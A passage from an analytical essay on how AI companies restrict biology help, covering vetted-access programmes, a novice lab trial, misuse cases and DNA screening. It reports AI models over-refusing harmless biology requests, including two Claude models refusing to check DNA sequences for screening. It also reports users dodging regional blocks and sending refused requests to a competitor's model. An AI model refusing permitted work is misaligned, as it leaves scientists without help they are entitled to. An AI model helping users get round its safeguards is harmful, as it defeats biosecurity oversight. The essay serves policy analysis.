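| Diagnose this laboratory's problem | OpenAI withholds the detail; Fable 5.2 passes the question to an Opus model, which may try | Probably a detailed answer | Probably a detailed answer, with analysis of the data |
| Plan the next experiments | As above | Probably a detailed answer | Probably a detailed answer |
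| Make the virus more harmful | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The word "probably" appears so often because the companies describe the users they accept in much more detail than the answers they allow. A vaccine laboratory clearly has an acceptable purpose under Trusted Access for Biology Research, but it cannot tell from the terms how a model will respond to a particular question about growing a virus. Some vaccine research, such as studies of how a virus escapes immunity, can also come close to the forbidden area, and even a vetted laboratory might have questions blocked there.

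For the second and third requests, trusted access mainly changes what the model is allowed to answer. A general model may already be able to find the fault in a culture, but the public version is only allowed to list common causes. With trusted access, it can compare the laboratory's records from good and bad batches, suggest the most likely cause and propose a way to check it.

The specialist model GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's general models, on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2. These tests cover literature searches, databases and protocol design. The largest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments. A laboratory that mostly needs help reading papers might do just as well with trusted access to a general model.

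The laboratory also has to arrange all this before the problem arises. OpenAI's form gives no deadline for a decision, and incomplete answers can delay the decision. Once approved, the laboratory can use the programme only for the activities in its application and has to report any material change. If it starts work on a second virus, it may therefore have to go back to OpenAI before asking for help.

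### Who is left out

Independent researchers have the fewest options. OpenAI requires a verifiable organisational affiliation, so a retired virologist or a freelance analyst cannot qualify alone for Trusted Access for Biology Research. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as open to "vetted individuals and organizations", but its November invitation mentioned only organisations. SecureBio based its BioTIER test on the assumption that verified researchers would get fuller answers, but the companies mostly verify researchers' employers.

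Students depend on their institutions in the same way. A university could include a supervised course in its application to OpenAI, because supervised education is an approved use. A student whose university has not applied, or whose supervisor sees no need for it, gets the public version.

Small laboratories may apply but can struggle to meet the conditions. OpenAI's examples of insider controls include dividing sensitive duties among several people, but in a start-up with three employees, the founder might have to approve users, oversee them and investigate any misuse, including the founder's own. The promise to cover other people's claims is also harder on a small company than on a large one with insurance and a legal department.

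Access also depends on where an organisation is based. Laboratories outside the United States waited almost five months longer than American ones to become eligible for GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic had admitted only US organisations by September. It planned to add foreign partners "as quickly as possible", but in coordination with the US government. Access for a vaccine institute in Brazil or Kenya therefore depends on decisions by a foreign company and a foreign government. When Anthropic announced the expansion of the LSVP, it did not say which countries were eligible.

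American researchers had to wait too. Anthropic enrolled the LSVP's first participants 11 weeks after launching Mythos 5, and the wait for open applications may have lasted up to five months. Export controls account for about three of the 11 weeks, and Anthropic seems to have spent the rest designing the programme and agreeing it with the government. During that time, biologists who needed the newest model could get it only if Anthropic had already selected them.

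There is little evidence about rejected applications. On the form for the GPT-Rosalind preview, OpenAI warned that it might be unable to admit some applicants, but said those applicants might be eligible later. The companies do not publish their reasons for refusals, and their published terms do not mention an independent appeal. A rejected scientist cannot easily tell whether the problem is the research, the laboratory's security or a shortage of places.

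### How much of the lost benefit vetting restores

The best argument for vetting is that it lets a company keep its public filter strict without holding back the research that stands to gain most. Checking a vaccine developer's identity, employer and project gives the company much better evidence of intent than the wording of a question does. The filters' main weakness is their reliance on that wording, and vetting addresses it more directly than another round of training would.

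Anthropic reported that nearly half of Mythos 5.1's protein designs for 12 targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with the usual 10–15%. At that rate, a laboratory with access to the model that can afford to test 100 designs would get nearly 50 working candidates instead of 10 to 15.

On three targets, the model's proteins also bound ten times more tightly than the best entries in earlier design competitions. One was a protein from Nipah virus, the kind of target that antiviral researchers study and a broad public filter would block. Anthropic noted in a footnote that its Nipah comparison covered only designs aimed at the same part of the protein. A competitor's design for a different part had done about as well as Anthropic's best, so the advantage on Nipah was smaller than the tenfold figure suggests.

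GPT-Rosalind also did well on unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, which tested whether it could predict how RNA sequences would behave and design new ones. OpenAI compared the model with 57 earlier scores by human experts, and it ranked above the 95th percentile in prediction and around the 84th in design. These rankings used the best of ten attempts, so a laboratory that cannot tell which attempt is best would get less from the model.

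These tests measure what a model can do for an approved user. The share of the lost benefit that vetting restores also depends on who does the blocked research. Suppose 1,000 laboratories regularly run into the filters and the companies admit 100 of them. Vetting restores at most 60% of what was lost if those 100 do 60% of the blocked work, but at most 10% if the work is spread evenly. Large drug companies probably do much of the drug design, but unusual ideas often come from small groups, and nobody has published figures on how the blocked work is distributed.

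Researchers outside biology have much less to gain from fuller answers. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks from several sciences, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Most of a virologist's project might depend on the difference between the two versions, though a physicist would hardly notice it.

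Anthropic could probably restore more of the benefit by opening the LSVP to its other models. Opus 5.5, for instance, nearly matches Mythos 5.2 at protein design when its safeguards are off. If the company is reluctant to give its strongest model to small or foreign laboratories, it could offer them an Opus model with fewer biology restrictions. It already offers security teams this kind of choice.

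### Whether vetting favours large firms

Critics can argue that a safety measure has become a commercial advantage for large drug companies. A large company already has a contract, an account manager, a security department and lawyers who can review the terms. Its scientists get fuller answers, while a competitor with five employees uses a public model that leaves out the useful part. OpenAI added to this impression by naming McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain as advisers that help organisations adopt GPT-Rosalind, since small laboratories seldom hire such consultancies.

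The size of the advantage depends on how good the public alternative is. It was larger under Fable 5's original filter than under Claude Opus 4's narrower restrictions. It also grows whenever the restricted models improve, unless the companies improve the public models' biology answers at the same pace.

Both companies have responded mainly by making their products cheaper for researchers. In August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 one-year subscriptions. Standard subscriptions are free, and those with five times the usage limits cost $15 a month. The head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution has to register first and can then add the other members. Anthropic's AI for Science programme also provides up to $50,000 in credits per project. OpenAI gives everyone a free add-on that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

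These offers help with money, but most small laboratories lack fuller answers for reasons other than money. Anthropic wrote in the same August announcement that biologists and chemists would "still be limited" to its Opus models. It says the credits do not include models that are closed to the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reported that the company, when it introduced the credits, also required a biosecurity review and excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran. A researcher could therefore pass a biosecurity review and receive thousands of dollars in credits, yet still have the same questions blocked as any member of the public.

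Claude Science, Anthropic's research workbench, is an app that runs on the ordinary models "with the same safeguards", according to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*. It is not a model with special permissions, despite what its name suggests. Organisations that need fuller answers have to apply separately for trusted access.

Rosalind Biodefense is a better reply because it provides money and permission, and small organisations can qualify. But it covers only defensive projects, so a university group looking for a drug to treat a rare metabolic disease would not qualify, even though its work might be less dangerous than much of what the programme supports.

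The companies could reduce the unfairness without lowering their standards. Universities already have biosafety committees that review experiments with dangerous organisms, and a company could accept a committee's approval as evidence of a legitimate purpose. A university could also hold one agreement for all its laboratories and take over the duties that a small group cannot manage. OpenAI's terms seem to allow this, since the customer is an organisation and can apply on behalf of its users. Researchers without an institution would still need someone else to vouch for them.

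### The risk from trusted accounts

Vetting creates a new danger because an approved account is more useful to an attacker than a public one. Someone who steals an approved account gets detailed dual-use answers without a jailbreak, at least until the owner notices. An approved scientist who turns to misuse doesn't need to steal an account and already has laboratory skills that a novice lacks.

The danger grows with the number of accounts. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 10% with 100 accounts and about 63% with 1,000. The 0.1% figure is invented, and most thieves would want trade secrets or free computing time, not a weapon. But the calculation shows that giving more laboratories access, which makes the programme fairer, also makes it less secure.

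Both companies limit the damage a stolen account could do by keeping some safeguards in place for everyone. Special Access customers still cannot get help with weaponisation, so a thief would get more help with laboratory work but no open instructions for an attack. This gives less protection the more a weapons project consists of ordinary dual-use steps. OpenAI considered help with such steps dangerous enough to withhold from the public, so it cannot regard that help as harmless when a thief can get it.

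OpenAI also makes customers responsible for their staff. Access reviews and a named overseer should catch some problems, and the duty to pay for damage gives organisations a reason to take these checks seriously. The 24-hour limit starts only when a customer suspects something, which is a weakness because a careful insider whose questions resemble normal work might raise no suspicion for months. The form also relies partly on the applicant's own declarations, though OpenAI can ask for documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

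Anthropic relies more on its own monitoring, which is why the 30-day rule exists. Storing conversations for a month lets it look for patterns that no single question reveals. A month of records does not cover a project that someone spreads over a year, unless the automated checks flag part of it early enough for Anthropic to investigate.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will make that investigation harder in some cases. The automated monitoring continues, but the customer's staff, not Anthropic's, will normally review what it flags. A large company can assign the review to a security team unconnected with the research, but in a small laboratory the reviewer may be a close colleague of the person who set off the alert, or the same person.

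## Did the limits reduce the risk of biological weapons?

The limits probably made the strongest models less useful to some people doing risky research, but nobody has measured whether they made an attack less likely. They could have made one less likely only if an unrestricted model would have given an attacker real help, the limits blocked that help, and the attacker could not get it elsewhere.

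The absence of an attack would be very weak evidence that the filters work. If the chance of an AI-assisted attack were 1 in 1,000 per year with no limits at all, two years would still pass without one 99.8% of the time. Evidence has to come instead from trials, from what companies find on their own platforms, and from comparisons between models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much the 2025 models could help a novice comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 76 could use the internet but not chatbots, while the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For eight weeks in the summer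 of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a general lesson on using chatbots, but no scientific instruction.

The trial used models with their safety classifiers switched off, including Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from the day of its release. It therefore came close to measuring the uplift that the 2025 filters were meant to prevent.

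The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete all three.

| Result | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
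| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

On the main measure, one fewer person succeeded in the group with AI than in the group without it. So few people succeeded that the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The clearest benefit was in growing cells. The difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

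Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish, assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The researchers combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The models probably helped a little and are unlikely to have helped enormously.

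Participants' experience is consistent with the models having a small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

### What the trial implies for the decisions of 2025

The result weakens the case that the models of 2025 could enable a novice to make a biological weapon. In Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Opus 4 had raised scores on written plans by a factor of 2.53, and the company treated a factor of 2.8 or less as acceptable. The whole plausible range for laboratory tasks is below 2.8. Planning scores and laboratory results measure different things, but together they suggest that a model could improve a novice's plan much more than the novice's chance of carrying it out.

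In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its tests had "clearly" put Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

None of this makes the precaution unreasonable when the companies took it. A trial organiser wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The result surprised most of the experts who had made predictions, so Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have assumed it.

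The organiser concluded that the risk was lower than most experts had thought, but still wanted companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters take months to build, and early use gives developers the feedback to reduce false positives. That supports OpenAI's argument for preparing with GPT-5. But a company can do much of this work without blocking anyone, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it ran its redesigned filter in the background on real traffic.

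The same post contains an argument against acting early. A company that keeps control of its model can tighten safeguards after release if a trial turns out badly, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. The companies had instead reasoned that they could start with safeguards and relax any that proved unnecessary. Either mistake can be corrected later, but a correction would not undo an attack that had already happened. The trial suggests that the risk of such an attack by novices was small in mid-2025.

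The trial does not rule out other dangers. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work. They also tested only beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. METR called for researchers to start designing trials with experts, which will be harder to run.

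### Evidence that points the other way

Novices do much better with AI on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared people with and without access to AI models on eight sets of questions and coding problems. Access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. On one DNA design task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778.

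The exception was a long virology task, on which the group without AI scored 0.582 and the group with AI scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. This makes it harder to read the study as a measure of weapons risk, since long virology tasks were among the results that worried Anthropic most in 2025. Still, the overall effect is large and well established, and much of a real project would consist of reading, design and analysis.

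A later study of the laboratory trial's records challenges the idea that manual skill was the main obstacle. In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, so the rest seemed to have failed at the lab work.

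*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the laboratory notebooks and found that many of these people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. It counted only 29 who had used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the manual step was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12.

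That is an upper estimate, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with current models might well show more uplift.

Other evidence also suggests that the 2025 result is out of date. In April 2026, early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biology filter off scored above the human experts on all of SecureBio's tests of specialist knowledge. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported in September that, in a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would within two to three years. The survey records informed opinion,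 though, and the experts who predicted the laboratory trial's result had been too pessimistic.

Even a large uplift in laboratory skill would not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker faces obstacles besides laboratory technique, and many potential attackers never try.

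### Five cases of worrying research

Researchers have a harder time studying whether the limits withheld anything from real users, because only the companies can see the conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support developing biological weapons. One was the chikungunya grant application that led to a ban in May.

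| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Grant application on making chikungunya virus more harmful | The filter blocked the requests; Claude later helped edit related research papers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | The researcher could get help only from Anthropic's weaker models |
| Grant application on viruses in the smallpox family | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on venoms, with a stated medical aim | The filter let most of the work through |
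| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | The filter let most of the work through |

The people involved were working scientists, and all five projects could have served medicine or public health. The chikungunya work was planned for a military research institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. These details looked bad, but secrecy is common in state research. Anthropic could not establish what the scientists intended and did not claim that they meant harm.

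The blocked chikungunya request prompted an investigation that uncovered a platform serving dozens of life scientists at civilian and military institutions. In that case, the filter was useful for monitoring, in addition to whatever information it withheld.

The cases also show that people had got past Anthropic's controls. All the researchers had evaded the company's block on users in their regions. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform, its operator was back within days. The smallpox-family application went through a leading model because it concerned weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In the venom and toxin cases, the filter worked as Anthropic had designed it. It was meant to keep known weapons from novices, and these users were specialists studying new compounds.

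The bird flu case is the best evidence that a limit reduced the help someone received. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only, because the filters on stronger models blocked that kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. The company was assessing its own safeguard, but its judgment is plausible because neither model could do expert-level research.

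None of the five cases involved Claude Fable 5. Its much broader filter may be the reason, but most of the cases date from May, before the model came out.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, though the review may have missed others. Most were "ordinary civilian science", and the company did not publish how many of the rest worried it. It did not see these cases as a sign that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat.

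It concluded that a filter cannot both permit the good uses of advanced biology and prevent the bad ones, and that such abilities can safely be offered only to vetted users. This conclusion suited Anthropic's interests, since the company had announced its own programme for vetted life scientists two weeks earlier. But the cases support it fairly well. A filter processes the text of a request, and in all five cases the troubling information was mostly about who was asking, for whom and from where.

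### Where else a blocked user could go

The chikungunya investigation also found that the platform's developers had arranged for a competitor's model to answer sensitive requests that Claude would refuse, so for those researchers, Anthropic's limit changed which company supplied the answer.

Safeguards vary widely between developers, even those that describe their safeguards as precautionary. According to Marshall and colleagues, Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for biological and similar weapons but added safeguards to both as a precaution. Gemini 3 Pro had reached an earlier alert threshold. Yet in the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far fewer dual-use requests than Claude Opus 4.7 did.

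The gap is widest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SecureBio put its dangerous biology questions to a wide range of models, and refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. The strictest were all closed models, available only through their developers. The strictest open-weight model refused fewer than half of the questions.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar test by the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Z.ai can add filters to its own online service, but people who run the model on their own computers bypass those filters and can also remove any refusal training.

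SecureBio estimated that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. If that holds for the skills an attacker needs, a limit on a closed model withholds a given ability for roughly four months, until an open-weight model offers it with weaker safeguards or none. The delay can still matter, for instance if defenders use it to prepare. But a filter seems to protect little if it covers a model that open-weight ones overtook a year ago.

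The open-weight models may have improved partly by copying the closed ones. Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Its research found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology even when few of the answers concern biology, and that it does not acquire Claude's safeguards. A biology filter does not prevent this kind of copying.

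One unrestricted model also makes it easier to justify releasing the next. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection compared it with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, by asking novices to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the study was too small for statistical significance. One person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score. Even a better comparison with an existing model would lack the fixed baseline that Anthropic and OpenAI use, so it could miss a gradual rise in uplift.

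The limits still have some value despite these alternatives, because some would-be attackers will use the chatbot they already know, and running a large open-weight model takes equipment and some skill. But the limits are much less likely to stop a determined person with months to work, which is the kind of attacker described in both companies' threat models.

More uniform rules would make each company's limits more useful. SecureBio wants a national standard that keeps advanced biology from unverified users by default, and independent tests of any model the US government buys. Marshall and colleagues point out that European Union obligations in effect since August 2025 already push developers to formalise their risk assessments. None of these measures could recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

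### Checking DNA orders instead

Another approach is to leave more of the information available and control access to the materials. Many biology projects need synthetic DNA, which researchers order from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Screening DNA orders has a clear advantage over a chatbot filter, because it applies whether the customer got the design from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. It should also hinder research less. A virologist may ask a model dozens of questions in a week but order DNA far less often, and most orders resemble nothing dangerous. When screening raises a false alarm, a person can review the order and the laboratory's credentials, and the usual result is a delay. These are reasons to expect a better trade-off, but they are not measurements of it.

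Filters can even hinder screening. In the BioFirewall test, two Claude models refused to check many of the sequences they were given.

The reply is that no single barrier is enough. Screening DNA orders can stop only people who buy from suppliers that screen, so it does nothing against a project that buys elsewhere or needs no ordered DNA. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the September cases, Gounder (2026) argued that the cases exposed gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research as well as in AI safety. AI may also weaken screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, which calls for "defense-in-depth governance" in its title, notes that AI agents have beaten the median expert at a test of evading such checks. An AI company that removed its filters because screening exists could therefore make that screening less reliable.

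As a hypothetical example, suppose screening stops 80% of attempts and a model's filter independently stops half of the rest. Then 10% get through, compared with 20% under screening alone. If half of the attackers use an open-weight model with no filter, 15% get through. The filter's effect falls from 10 percentage points to 5, while screening still stops 80% of attempts.

The barriers may not be independent either. People skilled enough to get past DNA screening may need no help from a chatbot. If so, a filter adds little to good screening, which is an argument for strengthening the screening first. Governments would have to require that. In February 2026 the US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the most significant policy development in its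 survey of the field. AI companies can change their filters in weeks without waiting for such a law.

### What the limits cost research

Researchers have measured how often models refuse harmless requests in tests. Nobody has published a measurement of how many experiments scientists delayed or dropped because of such refusals, or how often they got the answer somewhere else. Claims that the filters are holding back cures are predictions, as was Anthropic's own warning in February 2026 about the drawbacks of broad filters.

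Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT research plan. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three authors work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and the survey covered physicists and engineers as well as biologists. They found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. A limit on laboratory troubleshooting would leave most of these requests alone, but a filter triggered by the word "virus" could block a virologist's reading and writing too.

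The benefit is at least as uncertain. Weidener and colleagues call it an open question whether cautious filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly obstruct legitimate research. As a rough illustration, again with invented numbers, suppose that unrestricted models would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. Limits that prevent half of this added risk would save an average of 50 lives a year, and limits that prevent a tenth would save 10.

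If the limits delay a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a year, a week's delay would lead to about 19 deaths and a month's delay to about 83. The more effective limits would save enough lives to justify a week's delay but not a month's, and the less effective ones would justify neither. If an attack were ten times as likely, even the less effective limits would save 100 lives a year, so both sets would justify either delay. Reasonable people can disagree by more than a factor of ten about the chance of an attack, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the limits from the same evidence.

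Wintermute and colleagues think the wide variation in refusal rates suggests that developers have not agreed on how much research value to give up for safety. They argue that the acceptable level of risk is a matter of human values, and that a chatbot open to everyone should meet a different standard from a platform for verified scientists.

Withholding an answer that a textbook or an open-weight model would give delays scientists and prevents almost no harm. Limits are easiest to defend where the newest models can help with dangerous work in ways that people cannot yet find elsewhere, and hardest to defend for basic biology.
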